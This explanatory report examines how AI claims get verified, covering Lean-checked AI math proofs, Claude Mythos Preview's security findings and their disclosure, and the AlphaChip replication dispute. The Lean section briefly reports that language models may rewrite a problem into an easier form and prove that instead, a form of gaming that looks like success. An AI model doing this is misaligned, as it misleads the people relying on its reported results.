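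That summer Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a counterexample, found by Claude Fable, to the Jacobian conjecture. According to the conjecture, a function built from polynomials can be reversed if it stretches volumes by the same nonzero factor everywhere. The counterexample has a constant factor of −2 (the minus sign means it also flips space over) but sends several inputs to the same output, so it can't be reversed. It fits in a single social media post, and mathematicians could check it with ordinary algebra. The two-dimensional version of the conjecture is still open.

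On 1 August OpenAI released ten results from an early version of its model Astra. SiliconANGLE (2026) describes a 249-page manuscript with a computer-checkable proof of every result. One result was the first example of a "non-sofic" group, a structure that finite rearrangements can't approximate. Mathematicians had wondered since 1999 whether any existed. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the computing cost of finding the solutions at roughly $2,000 in total. That figure excludes failed attempts, and a researcher at the company said it had tried other major problems without success.

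The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. Whether a smooth flow can break down is one of the Millennium Prize Problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for solving each of them. On 8 September OpenAI announced a proof that it can. Under a smooth outside force, which the official problem allows, a vortex spirals inward and stretches until the fluid's speed becomes infinite. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours.

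OpenAI first described this result on a press call without publishing the proof, The Next Web reported, so outsiders could not yet check it. OpenAI published the proof within days and credited Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster with concurrent work on a related problem. Buckmaster had questioned whether OpenAI drew on their unpublished ideas, and the company denied that it had.

OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis on 26 October. The hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, the problem of choosing true or false for *n* variables to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving at most three of them. Trying every combination takes up to 2^*n* attempts, and computer scientists had assumed that even the best method needs a number of steps that grows exponentially with *n*. The AI found a method whose number of steps grows more slowly. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow wrote in *The Exponential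 Time Refutation* that the result came with a computer-checked proof and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

### How a proof checker works

OpenAI ran these checks in Lean, a programming language in which a person or an AI can write a theorem together with its proof. Every step has to follow from earlier ones by a fixed rule, or from a theorem that Lean has already checked. A small program called the kernel checks each step and rejects the proof if any step fails. The kernel works like a chess referee who can confirm that every move was legal without understanding why the players made it.

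Take the theorem that the sum of two even numbers is even. The writer first has to tell Lean that *m* is even if there is a whole number *a* with *m* = 2*a*. The proof then takes two even numbers, 2*a* and 2*b*, and rewrites their sum as

2*a* + 2*b* = 2(*a* + *b*)

Lean already has the rule that permits this step, so it accepts the proof. A research proof works the same way but may need hundreds of thousands of lines, because the writer can't skip steps that seem obvious.

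Lean has two loopholes that readers should check for. A writer can put the word "sorry" in place of a missing step, and Lean will process the rest of the file with a warning. OpenAI reported a "sorry" count of zero for its August results. A writer can also add an axiom, a statement that Lean accepts without proof, so readers also need to check which axioms the theorem depends on. In a discussion among Lean users about advice for newcomers, Rute (2025) first suggested checking whether the proof compiles, since many AI-written proofs don't, which means that Lean rejects them.

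Lean couldn't speed up verification while people had to write everything by hand. Quanta Magazine (2021) reported that Johan Commelin organized volunteers to formalize a difficult proof by Peter Scholze, another Fields medalist. The volunteers divided the proof into small intermediate results and took the ones that suited their expertise. One part, an argument of about eight pages, took them six months. Buzzard (2025) recalled that the other part, less than ten lines of the original text, took more than a year.

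AI has made formalizing proofs much faster. Logical Intelligence's *Aleph Prover* (2026) reported on 28 May, about a week after OpenAI's result, that the company's system had formalized the unit distance disproof. In June Boris Alexeev of OpenAI announced a version that assumed nothing beyond the axioms of mathematics, for which a model had written 1.2 million lines of Lean in three weeks. By August, OpenAI could release finished Lean proofs along with its announcement. Anyone with the files could rerun the check, whereas human referees can take years over a long proof.

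### What Lean can't check

Lean checks that a proof establishes the formal statement. It doesn't check that the formal statement means what the announcement claims.

Goldbach's conjecture, one of the oldest unsolved problems in mathematics, is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. If someone writes it in Lean but forgets "greater than 2", the statement becomes false, because the smallest sum of two primes is 2 + 2 = 4, so 2 is a counterexample. Lean would correctly accept a proof that this statement is false, but an announcement that AI had refuted Goldbach's conjecture would be wrong.

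Such mistakes happen. Jones (2026), in *Bugs in LLM generated proofs*, warned that a language model may rewrite a problem in an easier form and prove that instead. In the same month Tomas Skrivan, a Lean user, judged one public formal version of the Navier–Stokes problem "poorly done" and mostly AI-generated (Wieser, Skrivan and colleagues, 2026). The Chinese journalist 梦晨 (2026), in *数学家24小时驳回OpenAI攻破的猜想* ("Mathematician rejects OpenAI's solved conjecture within 24 hours"), cites an audit of five common Lean benchmarks. The audit produced 4,833 findings, including theorems that were only vacuously true, and everything it flagged had passed the machine check.

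A person therefore has to read the formal statement and the definitions behind it, which can be quick. In early October, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems, including a partial result on the Riemann hypothesis, which AI helped prove in full a month later. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) notes that the formal statement of the partial result is nine lines long and uses the definition of the zeta function already in Lean's library, which leaves little room for error. Statements about less common objects may need pages of new definitions, and a mistake in any of them could change what the theorem means.

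Only 42% of the October results came with a complete Lean proof, which leaves more than 200 problems for people to check by hand. Within four days of the release, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others. Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. They also reported that the model had attempted about 4,000 problems, context that Wood had asked for in May. OpenAI was therefore claiming full or partial success on roughly 9% of the problems attempted.

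The same gap appeared in December, when OpenAI posted six papers on four-dimensional spheres. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026), Lean accepted one counterexample to the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. One counterexample is enough to refute the conjecture, so the main result is proved. The papers also contain a broader claim, that there are infinitely many counterexamples, which the Lean proof doesn't cover.

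*Kaplansky's conjectures fail for torsion-free hyperbolic groups in positive characteristic* (2026) shows how to prevent this confusion. Its appendix matches the paper's theorems with their Lean versions and lists the results that nobody has formalized.

### The dispute over Connes's conjecture

Among OpenAI's ten August results was a disproof of the rigidity conjecture that the French mathematician Alain Connes proposed in the early 1980s. It concerns groups. A group is a collection of operations, such as the rotations of a cube, that one can combine and undo. From any group Γ mathematicians can build another object, its von Neumann algebra *L*(Γ). Different groups often produce the same algebra. Connes conjectured that this never happens if Γ has two special properties, so that

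*L*(Γ) ≅ *L*(Λ) implies Γ ≅ Λ

where ≅ means "has the same structure as".

The first property is called ICC, for infinite conjugacy classes. A group has it if, for every element *x* except the identity (the operation that does nothing), *gxg*⁻¹ takes infinitely many different values as *g* runs through the group. The second is Kazhdan's property (T), a kind of rigidity. Roughly, if the group acts on a space and almost fixes some direction, there must be a direction that it fixes exactly. Refuting the conjecture requires two different groups that have both properties and produce the same algebra.

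OpenAI's model built each of its groups from two parts, one acting on the other. The algebra depends on how the first part moves the points of a space attached to the second, but not on the rule for adding those points, so the model changed that rule. As a simplified example, the four two-digit binary numbers form different groups depending on whether you carry when you add them. Without carrying, 01 + 01 = 00, and any number added to itself gives zero. With carrying, 01 + 01 = 10, and you have to add four copies of 01 to get back to zero, keeping only the last two digits.

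A day after the announcement, J. L. Nielsen of the University of Kansas published a paper arguing that the counterexample failed. Nielsen had gone through all 37,000 lines of the Lean proof and concluded that one of the groups had neither property. Nielsen thought the group contained an element *x* that commutes with everything, so *gxg*⁻¹ = *x* for every *g*. Such an element produces one value instead of infinitely many, so the group can't be ICC. In Nielsen's view, OpenAI's code had proved the property for a transformed version of the group and missed such elements. Nielsen acknowledged that this depended on how two parts of the code fitted together.

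Nielsen also wrote the objections in Lean, and Lean accepted them. But Lean can't accept proofs both that a group is ICC and that it isn't, unless Lean or its axioms are faulty. The two sides must have been describing different groups or using different definitions, and only a person could work out which version matched Connes's conjecture.

Other mathematicians showed by different routes that the conjecture is false. Zhou (2026), in *ICC property (T) groups without W*-superrigidity*, gave another counterexample the same month. Zhou worked with a public OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and had a draft by 27 July, before OpenAI's announcement. Zhou's two groups have the same parts and addition rules, and differ only in how one part acts on the other. Nielsen's objections to OpenAI's code don't apply to them. Lean checked selected parts of the argument and Zhou checked the whole. Alpöge also reported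 that Claude Fable had solved five of OpenAI's ten problems, including Connes's conjecture, within a day and without internet access. Fable's argument about the conjecture differed from OpenAI's.

Nielsen's conclusion that the conjecture "remains open" was therefore wrong. That alone doesn't prove that OpenAI's groups work, but Zhou says they have both properties. *Connes's Rigidity Conjecture*, on the reference site MathWorld, credits OpenAI with the disproof. On 13 September, the Mastodon user theHigherGeometer (2026) was still sharing Nielsen's abstract, including the line that the conjecture remained open.

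### After the computer has finished

Machine checking is the fastest of three processes that begin when someone announces a proof. The second is people working to understand it. Henry Yuen, a computer scientist, had spent years on one of the ten problems OpenAI solved in August. The problem was to determine how quickly the chance of winning a quantum game falls when players repeat it many times. Yuen proved a slow minimum rate in 2016, and OpenAI's model proved that the chance falls exponentially.

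thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* includes Yuen's reaction. Yuen presumed that the proof was correct and thought the calculations might take an afternoon to check, but wrote that the Lean proof "doesn't give me any understanding". The manuscript went through the routine setup at length but introduced the crucial idea without comment. It didn't explain why anyone would have tried this approach or what else it could prove.

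Collas (2026) argues in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* that the real product of mathematics is human understanding, and that theorems and proofs are only its residue. Three days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, 25 Fields medalists signed an open letter criticizing AI companies for putting speed ahead of verification, credit and passing on understanding (Voss, 2026, *AI Ethics Row Over OpenAI's Navier-Stokes Proof*). The simpler proofs about 3-SAT show that understanding doesn't always take years. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reported that by November mathematicians were racing to simplify AI proofs. But people have to simplify them one at a time, and OpenAI had released 722 papers in a day.

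The third delay is formal recognition, which is slow by design for the Millennium Prize. The Clay Mathematics Institute will consider an award only after a recognized outlet has published the solution, at least two years have passed since publication, and mathematicians have generally accepted the result. Even if a journal had published the Navier–Stokes proof on the day OpenAI announced it, the institute could not consider it before September 2028. That wait is about 200 times as long as the agents took to find the proof. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reports that the company won't claim the prize.

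The institute wrote these rules for proofs that only people could check. Grigori Perelman posted a proof of the original Poincaré conjecture in 2002 and 2003, specialists spent years going through it, and the institute awarded the prize in 2010. With a Lean proof, the risk of a hidden error in the reasoning is no longer a good reason to wait two years. People still need some time to read the formal statement and decide who deserves credit.

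## Claude Mythos Preview: a security claim whose evidence could not be published

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it said had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software. More than 99% of them were still unfixed, and full descriptions would have helped attackers, so outsiders could examine very little of the evidence. OpenAI, by contrast, could publish a Lean proof along with its announcement and let anyone rerun the check. Later tests confirmed that Claude Mythos Preview was much better than earlier models at turning known flaws into working attacks, but it is still unclear how much better it was at finding flaws.

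### The April claim

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone misuse a program, for example to crash it or take control of the computer. An exploit is a working way to do so. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, claimed a leap in finding vulnerabilities and writing exploits. They reported that the model had found flaws in every major operating system and web browser, including a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. In a test on known flaws in the Firefox browser, Mythos Preview wrote a working exploit 181 times, while the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 had written two in several hundred attempts. The test left out some of Firefox's usual defences.

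The "thousands" of serious flaws were partly an extrapolation. The model had rated the severity of its own findings. Hired experts checked 198 of them and gave exactly the same rating as the model in 89% of cases. Carlini and colleagues assumed that the remaining findings would hold up about as well.

Anthropic didn't release the model to the public. It gave about 50 organizations access through a program called Project Glasswing, with up to $100 million in usage credits, so they could find and fix flaws in their own software before attackers had similar tools.

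### Why disclosure takes months

Security researchers normally practice coordinated disclosure. They report a flaw privately to the software's maintainers, give them time to write a fix, or patch, and publish the details once users have had a chance to install it. Anthropic's program update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), gives the usual limits as 90 days without a patch, or about 45 days after a patch comes out.

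If maintainers heard about a flaw on the day of the announcement and took the full 90 days to fix it, the patch would come out on 6 July. The details would follow on 20 August, four and a half months after the public heard the claim.

The wait can be much longer, because the 90 days begin only when someone reports the flaw. Anthropic wanted people to check most findings before reporting them, but it didn't have enough people to do this. Its partners were also slow to publish at first because, according to Quartz (2026), they had to keep their findings inside the program until Anthropic changed the rules in May. Tech Brew reports that the partners had originally asked for this confidentiality.

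### How Anthropic committed to findings it couldn't show

Anthropic committed in advance to some of its unpublished findings. In the April post, Carlini and colleagues printed a hash for each unpublished flaw or exploit they mentioned, and promised to replace each hash with the document itself within 135 days of reporting the flaw.

A hash is a short string of characters that a public formula computes from a document. The same document always gives the same hash, but changing a single comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to recover the document from the hash, or to write another document that matches it. So Anthropic could write a report on a browser flaw in April, publish only the hash, and release the report in August. Any reader could then compute the report's hash and compare it with the one from April. A match would show that Anthropic had that exact report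 in April.

The hash can't show that the report is correct. Carlini and colleagues point out that the files behind their hashes "could be empty" and a reader would have no way to tell. The April hashes also covered only the findings mentioned in the post, so they weren't evidence of thousands more.

On 22 May Anthropic opened a public ledger with a hash for each finding it had reported or planned to report. In *About this dashboard* (2026), Anthropic promises never to remove a hash, even if it withdraws the finding. Without that rule, a company could post hashes for many guesses, reveal the good ones and delete the rest. However, the ledger's commitment dates come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day a hash appeared online, so a cautious reader would rely only on the publication date.

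Anthropic was slow to reveal the findings behind the hashes. Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, checked the ledger in June and reported in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* that ten findings had passed the 90-day limit without any details. Anthropic hadn't updated the ledger since launching it almost three weeks earlier.

### Firefox, the British tests and curl

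Mozilla, which makes Firefox, supplied some of the first outside evidence. Fortune (2026) reported that on 21 April, two weeks after the announcement, Mozilla said it had used Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities. In March, *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) had reported 22 from two weeks of work with Opus 4.6. Mozilla was Anthropic's partner, so it wasn't a neutral judge, but it had little reason to have its engineers fix flaws that weren't real.

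The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that it solved 73% of expert-level exercises, which no model could solve before April 2025. It was also the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI thinks would take a person 20 hours. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. It failed to complete a simulated attack on an industrial system, though the version that partners received later completed it.

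Nobody defended the simulated networks, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended networks once it had access, but couldn't say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. The tests were independent evidence about exploits, but they couldn't show whether Anthropic had found thousands of flaws.

The most sceptical assessment came on 11 May from Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of curl. Curl is a small program for transferring data over the internet, and it runs on practically every phone, car and games console. Stenberg had been promised access to Mythos Preview but instead received a report from someone else who had run it on curl's code. The report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Stenberg wrote in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* that his team spent several hours on them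 and agreed with one, which was of low severity. Three were false alarms about behaviour that curl's documentation already described, and the last was an ordinary bug.

Stenberg concluded that the hype had been "primarily marketing". The report described about twenty ordinary bugs, with hardly any false alarms, but he saw no sign that Mythos Preview found flaws in a more advanced way than earlier AI tools. He acknowledged that it might do better on other software. He thought all modern AI models were good at this work, and much better than traditional code analyzers.

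### Why Firefox and curl gave different answers

The same model can look impressive or weak depending on whether older AI tools have already scanned the program it is tested on. In a hypothetical program with 100 flaws, older tools can find 90, and Mythos can find the same 90 plus five more. If nobody has scanned the program before, Mythos finds 95 flaws, though the older tools would have found nearly as many. If the older tools have already scanned it, Mythos finds only five new ones.

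Curl was close to the second case. Other AI tools had led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in the previous eight to ten months, including probably a dozen or more for vulnerabilities. Curl is also small, at 176,000 lines of code, and developers have rewritten the average line about four times. Firefox is far bigger, and the 22 flaws from March suggest there were many more to find.

The curl scan is better evidence of what Mythos Preview adds to older AI tools, while the Firefox results show how many flaws it can find in a large program that still has plenty. Neither result shows how much better the model is. A single scan of curl can't show whether the tool is weak or the program has almost no flaws left to find. Mozilla's total depends on how much time and computing went into the search, and Opus 4.6 might have found many of the same flaws with the same effort.

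The two projects also provide little evidence about more specialized software. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) argues that language models do best on code like their training data, such as popular open-source projects and browsers. It predicts that Mythos will do worst on industrial controls, medical devices and regional banking software.

### The test on classified systems

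In June a US official told the Associated Press that Mythos had found vulnerabilities in classified government systems within hours. Some people took this to mean that the model had broken into them. Constantin (2026) wrote in *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* that the dramatic version was "travelling faster than the facts". Intelligence agencies had run the model on their own systems to look for weaknesses, and nobody claimed that it had exploited what it found or that any real system had been compromised.

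Even the accurate version is weak evidence, because it came from one unnamed official who gave outsiders no way to judge how serious the flaws were or whether an older model would have found them. The headline of Fadilpašić's *Vulnerabilities uncovered in secret US government systems and software during testing* (2026) correctly refers to a test, but the summary on TechRadar stated that the government had "confirmed what the community already knows".

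### What Epoch AI concluded

On 11 June, 65 days after the announcement, Epoch AI published *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence. The review treats finding vulnerabilities and writing exploits as separate skills and reaches a different conclusion about each.

Epoch combined about fifteen exploit benchmarks into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval of three to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Newer and harder benchmarks showed a clear gap between the two models. Some people had thought they were equally good, partly because some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview and partly because both models scored near the maximum on several older tests.

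There was no comparable benchmark for finding flaws, so Epoch AI counted public records. Across 21 notable organizations, the number of high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Glasswing had also brought a surge of spending on the search, and Epoch AI couldn't separate the effect of the model from that of the spending. The start-up AISLE, whose tools had already scanned curl, claimed that even small open models could recognize several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. That is suggestive, but recognizing a flaw in preselected code is easier than finding it in a large program.

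Epoch thought the model's advantage in finding flaws probably lay in raising fewer false alarms and judging severity better. Later data make its judgment of severity look doubtful, at least in absolute terms. In September, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compared severity ratings for findings that both Claude and the maintainers had assessed. Claude had rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers had rated 51.3% that way.

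### The count in November

Anthropic publishes running totals for its search of open-source software. Alan Coopersmith posted the launch figures to a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (2026), and the latest are from Anthropic (2026):

| | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Possible vulnerabilities found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
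| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

Maintainers have clearly not kept up with the reports. All 1,596 reports from May had passed the 90-day limit by November, and even if all 629 patches fixed flaws from that group, about 60% of the group would still have no patch. Some of those reports were probably wrong, since Anthropic had sent most of them unchecked at the maintainers' request, and Anthropic may also have missed some patches.

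About 28,000 of the possible vulnerabilities had been neither reviewed by an outside firm nor sent to a maintainer, and no deadline applies to them. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* shortens the 90-day deadline to 30 days for severe flaws and 45 for others, starting with reports made in January 2027. This will speed up publication once Anthropic has reported a flaw, but it won't reduce the backlog of unreported ones.

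Garrity gives a harsher account of the same figures. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 fixes, the number marked in the ledger. It's not clear why the dashboard shows 629, though flaws whose details are still secret may account for some of the difference. He also found 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn findings. He compares the 217 fixes with all 37,966 possible flaws, which is a fair criticism of the program, since Anthropic had presented it as a way to secure critical software, but not of the model, because maintainers can't fix flaws that nobody has reported to them.

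### How strong is the case against the claim?

Some early complaints were weak. The blog post *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, by flyingpenguin, objected that Anthropic's 244-page report on the model spent only seven pages on its hacking skills and gave no comparison with a baseline. But Carlini and colleagues had made such comparisons in a separate technical post.

The sceptics have a better argument, which doesn't assume Anthropic was dishonest. The impressive totals come from searches with unusually large budgets, and when Mythos Preview searched a program that older AI tools had already covered, it found one minor flaw. A new result from curl supports this argument. Curl joined Anthropic's free scanning service in late October (Stenberg, *curl on OSS-Scanner*) and soon had 45 reports. By the time of Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026),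 Stenberg's team had rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities and confirmed six, all of low severity.

That is far below the 94.2% of findings that outside firms had judged to be real by November. The firms count a flaw as real even if someone has already reported it or the maintainer sees no need to fix it, and nobody had checked the curl reports before they went out. Curl also has few flaws left, so false alarms will make up a larger share of any list. Still, a maintainer wants to know how many reports are worth acting on, and 94.2% is much too high an estimate of that.

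Garrity traced 442 publicly recorded vulnerabilities to Anthropic, about 0.5% of all those published in 2026, and found that attackers had exploited two. This is mild evidence that the flaws were not an imminent danger. But Anthropic was trying to get them fixed before anyone could use them, and the count leaves out flaws that attackers find with AI and keep to themselves. Saxe argues in *Exploits don't cause cyberattacks* that more vulnerabilities needn't lead to proportionally more attacks, just as cheap chatbots that can pass for human hadn't brought the expected flood of scams.

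Opinions have moved in the meantime. 80,000 Hours posted an explainer about Mythos within days of the announcement. In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, its podcast host, Rob Wiblin, put himself at "50/50" on that question.

### Which parts have held up

The claim about exploits is confirmed. AISI's tests and Epoch's index both support it, and neither depends on the hidden flaws.

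It is also well established that Anthropic's models find thousands of real vulnerabilities. By November the outside firms had confirmed 6,009 of the 6,376 findings they reviewed. Although Anthropic hired these firms, the maintainers who wrote the 629 patches had no stake in its claims. But the total covers all Claude models, so it doesn't show exactly what Mythos Preview had found by April.

The severity of the flaws is less certain. By 22 May, reviewers had checked 1,752 flaws that the model rated high or critical. They agreed that 62.4% were that serious, a much lower rate of agreement than Anthropic had reported in April. If the same share held for all 6,202 flaws the model rated high or critical, nearly 3,900 would be that serious. The claim of "thousands" is therefore probably right, but maintainers have publicly confirmed far fewer.

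Nobody has confirmed that Mythos Preview was much better than earlier models at finding flaws. That would take a test in which Mythos Preview and an earlier model search the same unscanned programs with the same budget. Anyone with access to both models could run it without waiting for the flaws to be patched.

### Decisions made before the evidence was in

Governments and companies acted while most of the findings were still secret. In May the Pentagon confirmed that it was using Mythos to find and fix flaws in US government systems, according to Computing's *Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting*. At least one bank had joined Glasswing by 22 May, when maintainers had patched only 97 of the flaws Anthropic had reported. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on 2 June that about 150 more organizations would join, including power, water and healthcare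 providers in more than 15 countries.

These organizations didn't have to rely much on Anthropic's word. A bank that runs the model on its own code can check whether the reported flaws are real, and if they aren't, it has lost some staff time. If the organizations had waited for the public evidence, they would have left real flaws unfixed for months.

When a model is restricted, the people who lose access can't test whether the danger is real. Anthropic released a successor, Mythos 5, to selected defenders on 9 June. *Policy Pulse* (2026) reports that three days later the US government used its export-control powers to recall it worldwide. By then there was good public evidence that models of this kind could write exploits, but hardly any about how well they could attack a well-defended network.

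## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Outsiders tested Claude Mythos Preview within weeks. Results from the first large laboratory trial of chatbots and biology came out two and a half years after Amodei's warning to Congress. The table compares these two cases with the other five. Mathematics has two rows because OpenAI's 2025 mistake and its 2026 proof had opposite outcomes. The materials row covers only Berkeley's A-Lab.

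| Claim | Announced | First independent check | Lag in months | Main cause of delay | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: GPT-4 scored in the top 10% on the bar exam | 14 March 2023 | 18 May 2023 | 2 | No source for the percentile | Top 10% refuted, pass confirmed |
| Amodei (Anthropic): AI may soon let many more people carry out biological attacks | 25 July 2023 | February 2026 | 31 | Slow experiment, secret details | Unsettled |
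| Berkeley: A-Lab made 41 new compounds | 29 November 2023 | 8 January 2024 | 1 | X-ray patterns needed refitting | Novelty refuted, most syntheses upheld |
| OpenAI: o3 solved 25% of FrontierMath | 20 December 2024 | 18 April 2025 | 4 | No outside access | Released model scored 10%, later models far more |
| METR: AI slows experienced programmers by 19% | July 2025 | 24 February 2026 (by METR itself) | 7 | Slow experiment | Overtaken, with no reliable new figure |
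| OpenAI: GPT-5 solved ten open Erdős problems | Mid-October 2025 | Within days | 0 | None | Refuted |
| Anthropic: Mythos Preview is a leap in finding flaws and writing exploits | 7 April 2026 | By 11 May 2026 | 1 | Secrecy until flaws are fixed | Exploits confirmed, lead in finding flaws unsettled |
| OpenAI: a model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture | May 2026 | Same time | 0 | None | Confirmed |

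Two of these dates are debatable. RAND had tested chatbots on written attack plans by early 2024, but with too few teams to settle the question, so the biology row uses the date of the laboratory trial. METR's second experiment isn't independent, since METR made the original claim, but no outside group had repeated the trial with newer tools.

In six of the eight rows, an outsider published a check within four months. In the other two, the check required people to do real work under controlled conditions. Checkers who could use existing documents or data needed about two months at most.

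Much of the remaining delay came after the first check. Martínez waited ten more months for a journal to publish his bar exam analysis, and *Nature* corrected the A-Lab paper two years after critics posted their objections. Someone who hears a surprising claim may therefore get a good critique within a couple of months, but will probably have to judge that critique without a journal's help.

### Why checks come late

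The easiest delay to remove is the wait for access. OpenAI could have saved outsiders almost four months by letting Epoch test o3 before the announcement, though the result would still have applied only to the version Epoch tested.

Access to a model doesn't help if the missing evidence is somewhere else. Martínez could run GPT-4 himself, but he couldn't find the chart behind its percentile. Journals can require researchers to publish their data, and auditors can inspect data that must stay confidential. An auditor who had asked to see Toner-Rodgers's company records would probably have exposed the problem before economists started citing his results.

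Experiments with people are slow, and more money only partly fixes that. A larger budget would have bought the biology trial more participants, but it would not have shortened the eight weeks of laboratory work. Researchers could run trials on a regular schedule, so that they don't have to design each one from scratch. Forecasts can provide an estimate in the meantime, though the biology forecasts were mostly too high.

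Publishing sooner could do harm when secrecy protects the public. Anthropic's hashes can't be used to check whether its reports are right, but independent testers with confidential access could do so before the flaws are fixed.

Checking also brings little reward. Rereading FrontierMath's answer key doesn't attract readers the way a new score does, which may be why Epoch found its own errors so late. Funders could pay for audits directly, and a prediction market could reward someone who spots a mistake early.

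Companies will keep improving their models during tests, as they did during the biology trial, but they can keep old versions available so that testers can finish. Testers can also repeat the same test on each new model. Repeated tests show a trend, which goes out of date more slowly than a single score.

### AlphaChip, unsettled after five years

Google's AlphaChip, a system for arranging the parts of a computer chip, shows what can happen when the original data is never released. A chip has large blocks called macros, such as memory, and many more tiny components called standard cells. Engineers try to place the macros so that the wires between components are short and uncrowded.

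Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues (2021), in *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design*, reported that their method could do this in under six hours, with results as good as or better than those of human engineers. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a score. AlphaChip places macros on a grid one at a time and gets its score when all of them are in place. Fully wiring a chip to evaluate each attempt would take too long, so the score is based on an estimated cost:

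cost = wire length + ½ × density + ½ × congestion

Density measures how tightly the components are packed, and congestion measures how crowded the wires are. A lower cost is better. AlphaChip's critics used the weights of ½, partly on advice from Google engineers. The paper's main results were for five blocks of Google's own AI chips, the TPUs, and Google has not released those blocks.

The first outside replication appeared 20 months later. For *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023), Cheng, Kahng and colleagues rebuilt parts of the method that Google hadn't published as readable code. In their tests, AlphaChip generally did worse than commercial software and simulated annealing, a method from the 1980s that makes many small random changes to a layout and mostly keeps the ones that help. Kahng had written the commentary that introduced Google's paper in *Nature*.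 In September 2023, the journal withdrew that commentary and warned readers that Google's performance claims were in question (Retraction Watch, *Nature flags doubts over Google AI study, pulls commentary*, 2023).

*Nature* removed the warning a year later and published an addendum by Google's researchers. In *That Chip Has Sailed*, Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024) say the journal's investigation cleared them, and quote an editor as writing that "there is little that actually needs correcting". They argue that the critics never tested the real method. By their account, the critics skipped pre-training, in which AlphaChip practises on other chips first, used 26 processes instead of 512 to collect training experience, stopped the training too early and tested AlphaChip on older chip technology.

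The most serious of these objections concerned pre-training, but Google had already weakened it. In its January 2022 instructions, Google wrote that training from scratch on the public example gave results "comparable or better" than those reported in the paper with pre-training.

In *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, a peer-reviewed paper from late 2025, the critics answered most of the objections. They used the pre-trained version of AlphaChip that Google released in 2024, ran 256 collection processes, doubled the recommended training time and added designs in newer chip technology. In nine comparisons, annealing produced shorter wires than AlphaChip seven times and a lower estimated cost six times. AlphaChip did better on a measure of timing in at least five. The commercial program produced shorter wires than AlphaChip all nine times.

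AlphaChip also needed far more computing. On one processor design, counting each graphics chip as ten ordinary processors, the critics calculated 21,507 processor-hours for AlphaChip and 896 for annealing:

21,507 / 896 ≈ 24

Cheng and colleagues also found that the estimated cost was a poor predictor of the finished chip's wire length and timing. Its rank correlation was 0.40 with final wire length and below 0.1 with the two timing measures, where 1 would be a perfect match.

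These results are strong evidence against the general claim that AlphaChip beats older methods, but they can't show how it performed on Google's five blocks. Goldie and colleagues report that Google used AlphaChip layouts in three more generations of TPU, so the layouts were good enough to manufacture, though annealing might have done as well or better. They also describe a blind comparison on 20 blocks in 2020, in which AlphaChip beat one commercial program 13 to 4 and another 15 to 1, with the rest tied. That would be better evidence, but they say software licences prevent them from publishing a comparison with named products.

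People on both sides had something at stake. Kahng's group had developed one of the programs Google claimed to beat. The harshest critique, Markov's *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement* (2024), alleges serious errors in conduct and reporting. Goldie and colleagues deny any misconduct, and object that Markov works for a company that sells competing software and did not disclose that he had co-written one of the studies he reviewed.

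According to Wikipedia's *AlphaChip (controversy)*, as of 2026 no independent researcher had published a peer-reviewed replication that supported the original results. Google could settle much of the dispute by letting an outsider run annealing and commercial software on the original five blocks. Investors haven't waited for the dispute to be settled. 虎嗅网's *RSI 的新闭环* (2026), a Chinese report on AI in chip design, says that AlphaChip's team founded a start-up, Ricursive, valued at $4 billion.

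### Late evidence can favor either side

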